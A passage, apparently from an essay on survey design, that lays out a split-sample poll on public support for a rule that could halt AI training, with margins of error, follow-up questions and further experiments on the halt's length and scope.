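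Everyone would choose from the same answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose", with a "not sure" option. Both halves of the sample need to hear a drawback because almost any objection lowers support, and the pollster wants to measure the effect of mentioning the halt in particular.

In a poll of 3,000 people, 1,500 would get each drawback and 1,000 would get each verb. The pollster could measure the difference in support between the two drawbacks to within about 3.5 percentage points, and between any two verbs to within about 4.3. These margins assume support of around 60%, and weighting the sample would widen them somewhat, but a gap as large as Rugg's would still be obvious.

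Two further questions would show what supporters had in mind. The first is whether they think any AI company could meet the requirement today. The second is whether, if none could, training should stop until one can or companies should be allowed to continue with the best safeguards available. The pollster should ask both after the main question, so that they don't influence the answers to it.

If 80% supported the rule after hearing about costs and 75% after hearing about a halt, nearly all of the support would remain when people knew training might stop. If only 40% supported it after hearing about a halt, about half of the support would depend on people expecting training to continue. The follow-up questions would then separate supporters in the cost group who already expected a halt and accepted it from those who thought companies could pass. People might also answer differently if they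 heard that the halt would last ten years or that China would keep training, so a second experiment should vary the length of the halt and the countries it covers.
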